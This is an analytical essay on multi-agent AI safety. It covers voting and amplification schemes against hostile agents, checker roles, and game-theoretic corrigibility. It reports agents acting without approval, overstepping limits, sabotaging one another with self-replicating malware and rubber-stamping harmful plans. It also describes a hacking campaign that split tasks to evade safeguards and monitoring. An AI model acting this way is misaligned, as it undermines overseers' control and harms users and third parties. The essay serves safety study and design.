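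The gain also has to outweigh the losses from combining agents. Suppose a vote of three with perfect recognition makes each of the ten decisions. If ε is 1%, the combined system fails about 0.3% of the time, so it is stronger and safer than one agent. If ε is 10%, it fails about 25% of the time. The method improves safety only when ε is below about 3.5%, so the agents must already be fairly safe, and above that level it makes failure more likely.

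Voting costs some capability too, because the agents spend time arguing that they could have spent on the task. Christiano's condition for overall progress is

Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R,

where capability amplification adds Δ′ of capability and multiplies failure by R′, while reliability amplification costs Δ of capability and divides failure by R. Say that combining agents adds three units of capability and makes failure ten times as likely, and that a vote costs one unit. If the vote divides failure by four, it takes about 1.7 rounds of voting to undo the damage, for a net gain of 1.3 units. If it only halves failure, it takes 3.3 rounds and the system ends up weaker than it started. Christiano thought it quite plausible, but not certain, that some procedure would meet this condition.

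### Failure has to be rare on every input

The calculation fails for any input that turns most agents hostile. If a message turns each agent hostile 60% of the time, three agents have a hostile majority 65% of the time, so a majority vote is less safe than a single agent. One commenter on the proposal raised this objection and then asked where the hostility would come from. If agents turn hostile in response to particular inputs, some inputs should turn them hostile nearly every time. It is hard to see why the agents would fail at all if they only ever handle inputs too small to have that effect.

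The commenter was probably the alignment researcher Rohin Shah. The commenter described the comment as confused, and Shah wrote in his *Alignment Newsletter* that he was confused about reliability amplification.

Christiano's definition answers the objection by excluding such inputs, since it requires a benign policy to be benign on every input. His essay *Universality and security amplification* gives an example of the problem that remains. He imagines many copies of himself working together, and supposes that on one day in a million a copy feels an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. He hopes that a group of copies would want this on only one day in a billion.

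One of the three copies would have the urge on about three days in every million. To meet the billion-day target, the other two would have to thwart that copy on all but one in 3,000 of those days. Two of the three would have the urge on the same day only about once in 330 billion days, so nearly all of the remaining risk depends on how reliably the aligned agents resist a single hostile one.

The example explains how a person might turn hostile by chance, but the equivalent for a language model is less clear. One candidate is an unlucky series of random word choices early in a run. But if such a series is dangerous only in some tasks, the failure also depends on the input.

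### The agents have to be separate draws

Another commenter objected that combining three identical agents is no use. This is true if training has already determined whether the copies are loyal, but not if each run has some chance of turning hostile. In that case, three runs of the same model are three separate draws.

Christiano's ε could describe any of three situations. If 1% of runs turn hostile, a developer gets a new draw by running the model again. If 1% of training runs produce a hostile model, the developer has to train three models to get three draws. If the 1% is the probability that the training method always produces hostile models, even three separately trained models share a single draw. In all three situations, each agent has a 1% chance of being hostile, but the vote cuts the risk to 0.03% only in the first two, and only if the developer makes a separate draw for each agent.

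### Aligned agents have to recognise good proposals

Ordinary redundant computing relies on all the working computers giving the same right answer. Christiano points out that agents may have many acceptable actions. Suppose there are 99 good actions and one bad one, and every agent picks among the 100 at random. If agents that pick different good actions can't agree on one of them, nothing distinguishes the bad action from the other 99, so no vote can reduce the failure rate below 1%.

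For the firm, this makes reviewing code different from writing it. Two aligned reviewers who know that a pull request is harmful will both vote to reject it, but two aligned coding agents asked to fix a security hole may propose different fixes. Each then has to judge whether the other's fix would work.

They don't need to judge perfectly. Suppose aligned agents always approve good proposals, and each mistakenly approves a hostile one with probability m, independently of the other. One mistaken approval produces a three-way tie, and two give the hostile agent a win, so

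q = ⅔m(1 − m) + m².

The vote beats a random choice when m is below about 41%. With m at 10%, q is 7%, and a group with ε at 1% fails 0.24% of the time, about a quarter as often as one agent. If the aligned agents approve only their own proposals, every proposal gets one vote and the advantage disappears.

The experiments on teams of language models suggest that agents have a limited ability to recognise good proposals. In the MATH-500 test by Pappu and colleagues, the team beat its average member but not its best one, so it must sometimes have failed to adopt a right answer that was available. Some of the gain over the average member may have come from members who already agreed, which requires no skill at recognising good proposals.

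The wrong answers in that test were honest mistakes. A hostile agent would look for the wrong answer its colleagues are most likely to approve, and AI judges' preference for models like themselves could help it find one. An experiment with two honest agents and a third trying to mislead them would give a much better estimate of m.

### Abilities have to be balanced

Christiano concedes that his scheme fails against a powerful adversary. If two friendly people deliberate with a malicious superintelligence, the superintelligence will probably have far more influence than its one vote would give it. If each agent has a 1% chance of being hostile, a group of three has about a 3% chance of including a hostile member. If that member always gets its way, the group will fail about three times as often as a single agent would.

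The hostile agent can do harm even if its own proposal never wins, by tilting the choice between the two aligned proposals towards the one with a flaw that nobody else has noticed. Aligned agents of similar ability can counteract this by picking the better proposal, but not if the flaw is too subtle for them to see.

This condition is hard to satisfy together with the requirement for separate draws. Copies of one model have equal abilities, but they are the agents most likely to share a hidden loyalty or a trigger. Models from different companies share less, but the weaker ones may be easy for a stronger one to mislead. Sealing the votes would prevent persuasion, but also the discussion that aligned agents need when there are many good answers.

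### No agent may become indispensable

Agents that carry out a long task have to agree on more than one action. Suppose three coding agents each work out a way to move a firm's customer records to a new database, and the group votes for agent A's first step. If A doesn't share the rest of its plan, the other two can't finish the job or tell whether A's next step is part of that plan. Voting on every step then provides no real check on A, and the group is no safer than A alone.

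To avoid this, Christiano requires that the agents can build a shared version of any private plan one of them would have used, so that any of them could take over if another failed. He adds that it would be enough for each pair to share a plan, as long as the third agent could arbitrate if the two later disagreed.

MAKER didn't face this problem with the Towers of Hanoi, because each new agent could get all the information it needed from the position of the disks. In a software project, the code rarely contains everything a new agent needs to know. Written plans can supply much of what is missing, but a hostile agent could also use a plan to mislead whoever reads it next.

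### Security amplification

Christiano's companion proposal from the same month, *Universality and security amplification*, addresses the inputs that reliability amplification leaves out. It uses "attack" to mean a situation that consistently turns an agent hostile. If a clever argument persuades one copy of Christiano to sabotage the group, the same argument would persuade ten copies. Security amplification is meant to combine agents into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them.

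His main idea, meta-execution, is that no agent should see the whole input. One agent reads a single word and answers questions about it, others combine these answers into the meaning of a sentence, and so on. A phrase that would make any agent that read it behave unsafely might then pass through the group without any agent reading it in full.

To argue that this makes attacks harder, Christiano defines the complexity of a query Q as −log µ(Q), where µ(Q) is the chance that a hypothetical process for generating random queries produces Q. Measured in bits, a query that the process produces one time in a million has a complexity of about 20. If the simplest attack on one agent has complexity kᴬ, and the group can break every query into pieces with complexity below kᴬ, then no single piece can be an attack.

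The parts of a query have to be simpler than the query itself, which isn't guaranteed. Suppose that half the time the process makes a query by inventing a larger one and taking one of its 16 parts at random. A part is then at least 1/32 as likely as all the queries that contain it combined. So the part is simpler than the original query if the original accounts for less than 1/32 of that combined probability, which means somebody who saw only the part would still lack about five bits of information about the original. "When did it happen?" easily passes this test, since it could belong to thousands of questions. Christiano was sure his definition wasn't the right one and hoped somebody would improve on it.

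The simplest pieces also have to be safe, and Christiano thought people could test this. Ten people who each invent a query every 30 seconds would produce about two million in a working year, and by concentrating on suspicious queries they could find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as fast as by random sampling. He felt fairly comfortable assuming that 10⁸ random queries (about 27 bits) contain no attack on a careful, well-briefed person, but not that 10³⁰ (about 100 bits) contain none.

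Another defence, which Shah explains in his summary, is for an agent to write a subquestion in many ways and pick one at random, so that an attacker can't be sure of triggering the failure. This turns a shared trigger into a rare chance failure, which a vote can reduce. If one wording in 20 is dangerous, each agent fails 5% of the time instead of every time. Three agents that choose their wordings separately would have a hostile majority only 0.7% of the time.

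### What security amplification leaves unsolved

Christiano later added a note that meta-execution can't work on its own, though he still found the general approach plausible. Some abilities can't be broken into pieces. A translator may have learned French without being able to explain how, and a group in which nobody sees the whole sentence will translate it badly. He proposed to break tasks down anyway and accept some loss of ability, hoping that enough simple agents together could still become arbitrarily capable, though he didn't know whether they could.

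A wrong argument might also convince the agents at every level. They could find it persuasive, examine a summary of how they judged it, find that persuasive as well, and continue in this way without noticing the error. More rounds of security amplification wouldn't stop such an argument. Christiano had trouble thinking of a plausible example and wasn't sure that such an argument should count as an attack.

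A group of well-behaved agents may still behave badly. In an example from *Universality and security amplification*, one agent answers the question "What does the user want?" and another works out how best to serve those values. Each step looks innocent, but the group may now be pursuing its own idea of the user's values instead of accepting correction. An entry in *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano's contest for criticisms of his approach, argues that meta-execution appears to be Turing complete, which means that it can carry out any computation a computer can. An attacker might therefore be able to build an input that makes a group of honest agents carry out a harmful program.

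Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, an institute that studies AI alignment, objected to the wider plan that combines these steps. He said that Christiano's replies answered some of his objections individually but seemed to make other difficulties worse, and he saw no "consistent simultaneous setting of the variables where this whole scheme works". The conflict between balanced abilities and separate draws is a small example of this problem, because each premise is believable for some group of agents, but the argument works only if they all hold for the same group.

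### Hostile conduct that begins by chance

The table shows how a group of three agents performs when each has a 1% chance of being hostile, except in the row on inputs, which assumes 60%.

| Threat | Premise that fails | Failure rate of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance turns each agent separately | none | 0.03% |
| Training made all the copies hostile or none | separate draws | 1% |
| An input turns each agent 60% of the time | rare failure on every input | 65% on that input |
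| Aligned agents can't tell good proposals from bad | recognition | 1% |
| A hostile agent can always persuade the others | balanced abilities | 3% |
| Only one agent knows the plan | a shared plan | about 1% |

Christiano built his scheme for the threat in the top row, where an agent turns hostile at random and then does as much harm as it can. Suppose that each of the firm's five reviewers independently has a 10% chance of turning hostile on each pull request, and always votes wrong when it does. Over 1,000 pull requests, the reviewers deliberately cast about 500 wrong votes, but the majority gets only about 9 decisions wrong, the same as when the errors were accidental. An adversary who could choose where to place those 500 wrong votes would make the majority wrong on 166 decisions. For a yes/no vote, whether hostile reviewers can choose when to turn matters much more than what they intend.

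Real agents probably fit this description only in part. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its runs in AISI's tests. If those runs had been independent, a majority in a group of three would have misbehaved about 11% of the time. That is an improvement but still far from safe, and the runs weren't fully independent.

The firm can help keep the draws separate by starting every review in a fresh run with no notes from earlier ones. Suppose a reviewer has a 1% chance of turning hostile on each pull request. With fresh runs, the chance stays at 1%, and a panel of five has a hostile majority about once in 100,000 pull requests. If each reviewer instead works in one long session and never recovers once it has turned, it has about a 50% chance of being hostile by the 69th pull request, and the panel has the same chance of a hostile majority. Restarting the reviewers doesn't help if something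 in the pull request itself turns them, since all five will read it again.

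## What separate roles and mutual review add to voting

The five reviewers on the firm's panel do the same job and have equal votes. They all read the same pull request, so whatever misleads one may mislead the others. Firms usually give people different roles, and many AI systems now do too, dividing the work between managers, authors and checkers.

### How a checker differs from a voter

If five agents each write an answer and the group uses the most common one, the group is right only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one. If checkers judge answers that other agents have written, the right answer can be rare, as long as the checkers approve it more often than they approve wrong ones.

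Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, tested a simple version of this. One agent writes an answer, and several checkers separately approve or reject it. If too few approve, the author starts again. Let b be the share of the author's answers that are bad, and let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that a bad answer and a good one get enough approvals. The share of bad answers among those that pass is

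b × p₁ / (b × p₁ + (1 − b) × p₂),

which is lower than b whenever p₁ is lower than p₂.

In the first test, GPT-4o-mini solved a mathematics problem, and a scripted user then insisted on a wrong answer. The model's final answer was wrong in 62 of 100 trials. If the wrong answers all agreed, a majority vote among five such answers would be wrong about 72% of the time. Individual checkers approved 73% of the right answers and 21% of the wrong ones. With six checkers, 15.6% of the accepted answers were wrong, at 6.6 times the cost of an unchecked answer. The paper gives the threshold for acceptance as four approvals out of six, but its predictions fit a threshold of three. In the second test, a customer-service bot revealed a password in 11 of 50 trials (22%), and checkers cut the rate to 3.2%.

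These were two narrow tests on old models, but they illustrate advantages a checker can have over a voter. A checker can have different information. In the mathematics test, the checkers saw the problem and the final answer but not the user's insistence, so it couldn't mislead them as it had misled the author. A checker may also have an easier task, since noticing a password in a reply is easier than resisting a trick designed to extract it. And a checker can sometimes compare the work with evidence, by running a program or reading a source.

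A checker without any of these advantages is just another reviewer with the same blind spots, and it will tend to approve the author's misconceptions if the two run on similar models.

Some bad answers are also more convincing than others. Watts and Sokol estimated that each tenfold cut in failures on the mathematics problem would add 3.8 times the cost of an unchecked answer if all bad answers were equally convincing, and 9.9 times when they allowed for differences. An adversarial author would try to write a bad answer that is more convincing than any good one. If it succeeds, then as checking gets stricter, that bad answer eventually makes up most of what passes.

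### Four devices and what they protect against

The simplest method is to separate roles so that no agent approves its own work. In the system that Vijayaraghavan and colleagues built, the agents that write code can't declare it finished, and a critic can reject it even if every other agent is satisfied. They report that the system intercepts over 90% of errors before users see them and adds 38.6% overhead. However, they were describing their own company's product, and the interception rate is hard to measure because some errors may go unnoticed.

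Some evidence suggests that the arrangement of roles matters when members are faulty. Huang and colleagues, cited by Vijayaraghavan and colleagues, planted clumsy or malicious agents in groups with different structures. A hierarchy lost 5.5% of its performance, while two other structures lost 10.5% and 23.7%.

Separate roles also concentrate power. If each agent has a 10% chance of being disloyal and a single checker has the final say, the chance that a disloyal agent controls every approval is 10%, compared with 0.86% for the panel of five independent reviewers.

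The firm can also restrict what each agent sees. If reviewers tend to trust misleading descriptions, the firm can hide the description of a change from some of them. Those reviewers may then misunderstand what the change is for, so it makes sense to let others see the description. Waites argues that software can enforce such limits better than human institutions can. A person told not to look up the author of an anonymous manuscript may do it anyway, but an agent without a function for opening a file can't open it. That argument is too optimistic for agents that can attack the software around them, as the agents in the July incident did.

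Restricting information can also hide harm. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign in which hackers had Claude split the work into harmless-looking pieces and pass them to other Claude agents. According to Anderson, splitting the work got it past the safeguards, including Anthropic's monitoring. Christiano had hoped to protect agents by showing each one only a fragment of a dangerous input, but the hackers used the same technique to stop agents from recognising a dangerous task.

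The third device is an outside test, which checks the work against something other than an agent's opinion. It can catch an error that all the reviewers share, unless whoever wrote the test shares it too. The agent that did the work must also not be able to change the test. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues set the acceptance criteria before the work starts, which makes it harder to adjust the standard to fit the result.

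The fourth device is to give agents opposed incentives. In the same system, planners push for completeness, the agents that carry out the plan push for practicality, and critics push for correctness. Work advances only when all of them accept it. Waites recounts an early experiment by Irving and colleagues in which a program had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. The program's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing agents chose the pixels.

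An incentive for a language model is often just an instruction. Telling a reviewer to look for faults may make it search harder, but won't give it knowledge it lacks or remove a hidden aim. Opposed goals can also cause conflict between agents. Anderson describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave agents a shared codebase and told them to convert it to different programming languages. The agents often tried to shut each other down, and some used self-replicating malware.

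| Device | Against random failure | Against systematic failure | Against adversarial failure | Risk it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate roles | A checker catches many slips | Helps if author and checker have different blind spots | A disloyal author needs a checker to err or collude | One disloyal checker or manager may control the result |
| Restricted information | Little help, and missing context may cause slips | Keeps a misleading cue away from some agents | Limits persuasion and knowledge of the checks | Nobody sees the harm in the whole |
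| Outside tests | Strong for anything the tests cover | Strong if the tests don't contain the same mistake | Persuasion fails, but an author can aim to pass | Reviewers approve whatever passes |
| Opposed incentives | Critics search harder | Weak if the critics lack the same knowledge | Helps if a loyal critic is able enough | False alarms and sabotage |

### A writer, a fact-checker and a critic

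Waites built a system that writes documents from a set of sources, using agents with separate roles and restricted information. The Composer drafts the text. The Corroborator compares the draft with the sources and classifies it as substantiated or fabricated. The Critic, which can see the draft and the assignment but not the sources, scores the draft from 0 to 100. The Composer revises until the Corroborator accepts the draft and the Critic scores it at least 85.

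The Critic works without the sources because a reader who knows that evidence exists may accept a claim even if the draft never presents that evidence. A reader without the sources is more likely to notice the gap. The Corroborator looks for claims that have no evidence at all.

In January and February 2026, the system attempted 474 tasks and completed 327. The Corroborator reviewed 733 documents and classed 381 of them, or 52%, as fabricated. A single unsupported claim was enough for that label, so the figure doesn't mean that the Composer invented half of its work. The Corroborator once rejected drafts in six projects in a row, partly because the sources didn't document features that the system really had.

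The 52% is also the Corroborator's own verdict, which nobody checked systematically. Waites takes the nearly even split as a sign of genuine quality control, but random verdicts would also split the documents about evenly. The Critic's scores are also hard to interpret. They rose about 25 points on average between first and last drafts, but some rise was almost inevitable because the Composer kept revising until the score reached 85.

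The most interesting evidence is a single case in which the Composer had to summarise the themes of a body of research. The Composer had only a list of search results with titles, authors and short extracts, so it couldn't do the task honestly.

| Draft | What the Composer did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invented themes and frameworks | Rejected by the Corroborator |
| 2 | Pointed out the problem and asked for clarification | Rejected by the Corroborator |
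| 3 | Listed the titles and authors accurately | 28 from the Critic |
| 4 | Refused to invent a summary and offered four alternatives | 85 from the Critic |
| 5 | Developed the refusal and suggested how to prevent the problem | 92 from the Critic |

The Composer had no instruction to refuse. Waites attributes its refusal to the combination of the two checks, because the Corroborator blocked invention and the Critic gave a low score to an accurate but inadequate list. However, the Composer had already admitted the problem in its second draft, before the Critic had read anything, so the Corroborator alone may have been enough to stop the invention. The Critic may mainly have improved how the Composer refused.

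Nothing here shows that separating the roles caused the good results. Waites didn't run the same tasks with one agent checking its own drafts, or with a Critic that could see the sources. All the agents ran on Claude 4.5 models, and people supervised the work throughout.

The system also wrote the paper about itself, under Waites's direction. While writing, it had access to theories of institutional design, from which the Composer may have learned how to phrase a refusal and the Critic to reward one. An earlier case without those theories followed a similar course. Waites acknowledges these limits and calls for controlled experiments. The study also included no agent trying to deceive the others, so it provides little evidence about adversarial failure.

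### Organisations that behaved worse than one agent

Shen and colleagues compared organisations of agents with single agents running on the same model, using 12 tasks in which business goals conflict with ethics. In ten, the agents had to give consulting advice on business problems taken from US cases in which regulators had accused real companies of breaking the law. In the other two, they had to build software. One was a news recommender that could gain views by promoting misinformation, and the other was a hospital system that could save money by not treating patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

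In one consulting task reported by Shen and colleagues, a regional bank wanted to earn more from consumer loans. On scales from 0 to 1, a single Claude Opus 4.1 agent scored 0.1 for business value and 1.0 for ethics. An organisation of agents running on the same model scored 0.8 for business value and 0.35 for ethics. The single agent refused to target the most profitable customers, calling this predatory lending, and proposed programmes to improve customers' finances. The organisation proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing, and included a plan to minimise scrutiny from regulators.

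An AI judge produced these scores, but human raters found the same pattern across the consulting tasks. They rated 74 proposals without knowing which kind of system had written each one, and gave the organisations an average ethics score of 0.38 and the single agents 0.72.

Shen and colleagues read the agents' records to find out why. One cause was that ethical constraints got lost when a manager divided the work. Agents with broad roles raised concerns, but those responsible for web searches or financial projections did their part without considering the whole. In the news task, most single agents combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for unverified sources, while most organisations used a language model without any.

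Even a careful manager can lose constraints this way. If it includes a safety rule in each sub-task 95% of the time, the chance that five sub-tasks all include the rule is only 77%.

Another cause was that reviewers approved work without really checking it. In one run of the news task, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced algorithm, but approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict. Reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve whatever passed. Shen and colleagues suggest that each agent may have assumed another agent was responsible for ethics, and report that simple review-based remedies didn't close the gap.

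Agents also ignored colleagues who objected. In the consulting tasks, when some agents raised ethical concerns by email, others didn't respond, left the objectors out of later emails and carried on with whoever was willing. A refusal therefore removed only one contributor from the organisation's work, whereas it would have ended the work if a single agent had been doing it.

Facts can also get lost between roles. In an informal experiment, Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations*, five agents ran a simulated service company after an outage at a customer's site. The finance agent left a decision that had helped cause the outage out of its note. The engineering agent worked from that note, and the operations agent worked from the engineering agent's. The company's records ended up with a false account that could have denied the customer compensation. All five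 agents then received the decisive evidence, but none corrected the records. A single agent in the same scenario didn't make this error.

The post doesn't say how often this failure happened, and several of the scenarios tested didn't produce it. In some of those, all the agents could read one shared document, which suggests the firm could remedy the problem by attaching the original security requirements to every sub-task. No agent would then have to rely on a colleague's summary.

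### When the organisation's disadvantage shrinks

With Claude Opus 4.5, the organisations' disadvantage on ethics relative to single agents nearly disappeared in the consulting and sepsis tasks. It stayed at 0.14 in the news task, where single agents and organisations had become more cautious by the same amount.

This suggests that better training of individual agents can prevent some of the failures that arise from organising them, though not reliably. In two of the consulting scenarios, organisations running on Opus 4.5 still produced a few proposals with very low ethics scores, which the averages don't show. These proposals matter more than the average if one harmful plan can do serious damage.

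Other models had a small gap for less reassuring reasons. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, so an organisation had less room to do worse. Agents running on GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format, which made the organisations less effective than a single agent.

Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consulting organisations with 3 to 16 agents and various hierarchies and patterns of contact. Surprisingly, the gap didn't depend strongly on any of these features, but it did depend on the share of agents instructed to ignore ethics. The samples didn't include every possible arrangement, though, and a critic with a real veto might have made more difference than a new reporting line.

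The tasks were also designed to set profit against ethics. The results therefore show that an organisation does worse than a single agent with some models on realistic work, but not how often this happens in ordinary organisations.

### Corrigible agents in an incorrigible group

An organisation can also lose a safety property that all its members have. An agent is corrigible if it allows people to correct it or switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) explains why an agent that is unsure what people want may have a reason to be corrigible.

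Suppose an agent thinks that an action has a 60% chance of gaining its user 10 points and a 40% chance of losing them 10. Acting at once is worth 2 points on average, and switching itself off is worth nothing. Waiting for approval is worth 6 points on average if the user allows the action only when it would help. But if the user sometimes makes the wrong choice, an agent that is confident enough about an action will expect to do better by not asking.

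*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) extends this to several agents with the same overseer. They call an agent individually corrigible if it is willing to wait for approval when all the others are off. A group is corrigible only if every agent waiting is an equilibrium, meaning that none would gain by changing its own choice alone. There must also be no equilibrium in which an agent strictly prefers acting, or switching itself off, to waiting.

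The paper's example is a firm with two advertising campaigns, each run by one agent. Both agents want the firm to make money. Each expects its own campaign to gain about half a point if it runs alone, and expects the other's to lose about as much. If both run, the first gets 40% of the budget and the second gets 60%. A marketing manager knows what each campaign would really earn but sometimes chooses badly.

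If the other agent is off, each agent expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching without approval, so both are individually corrigible. The table shows what they expect when both are on, with agent 1's figure first.

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

If both agents are waiting, agent 1 can raise its expected result from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching. Agent 2 can then raise its own from 0.03 to 0.10 by launching too. At that point neither gains by going back to waiting, so both launch without approval, although each expects a worse result than if both had waited.

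Waiting is a problem because it lets the manager run only the other agent's campaign, which each agent expects to lose money. This wouldn't matter if the manager never chose badly, because waiting would then only give the manager more options.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that a group of corrigible agents stays corrigible if the value of their combined actions is always the sum of each action's separate value, so that what one agent adds doesn't depend on what the other does. The result no longer holds when the actions interact. With the example's settings, an agent waits as long as it expects its action to add no more than 0.5. An agent that expects to add 0.4 would wait. But if the two actions together bring a bonus of 0.15, it expects to add 0.55 once the other agent has acted, and goes ahead without asking. This could happen with two coding agents whose changes work better together.

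Rivalry can have a similar effect. In another example from Agrawal and colleagues, two countries use AI systems to respond to a cyber crisis. Each system would wait for human approval if the other were off. Both do best if both wait, scoring 6 each. But if each expects the other to act without approval, both do so and score 3 each.

These are mathematical examples in which two agents choose at the same moment and can't communicate. The agents in the advertising example are also barely corrigible to begin with, preferring to wait by only 0.01. Agrawal and colleagues say that they found the effect for many other ways of combining the values, but they didn't test whether language models behave like this. Their result shows that testing each agent's willingness to wait doesn't prove that the group will wait, because an agent with no harmful aim may still act first if it expects another to act.

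### The same agents under different rules

The objectors' behaviour in the consulting tasks shows how much can depend on an organisation's rules. Suppose each of five agents independently refuses 90% of harmful requests and wrongly refuses 10% of good ones.

| Rule | Harmful requests that go ahead | Good requests that fail |
|---|---|---|
| One agent decides | 10% | 10% |
| Any agent can stop the work | 0.001% | 41% |
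| The majority decides | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| Work continues with any agent that agrees | 41% | 0.001% |

With the same members, the organisation can be 10,000 times safer than one agent or four times more dangerous, depending on the rule. The last rule is a simplified version of what happened when agents stopped emailing the objectors. It is also the best rule for getting good work done, so a firm that judges its organisation only by completed tasks could adopt it without noticing the danger. If the agents are copies that always refuse or agree together, all four rules let through 10% of harmful requests.

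Testing the agents individually would give the same 10% under every rule, so the firm has to test the organisation as a whole, for example by sending it harmful requests and counting how many it carries out. It should compare the result with that of a single agent on the same budget. If the organisation does worse, the firm can trace a few failures through the records to find where a constraint disappeared or an objection went unanswered. A failure caused by the rules is systematic, so it will tend to recur, but one change to the rules may remove it. For instance, the firm could send every objection to an engineer and make the other agents wait until the engineer replies.
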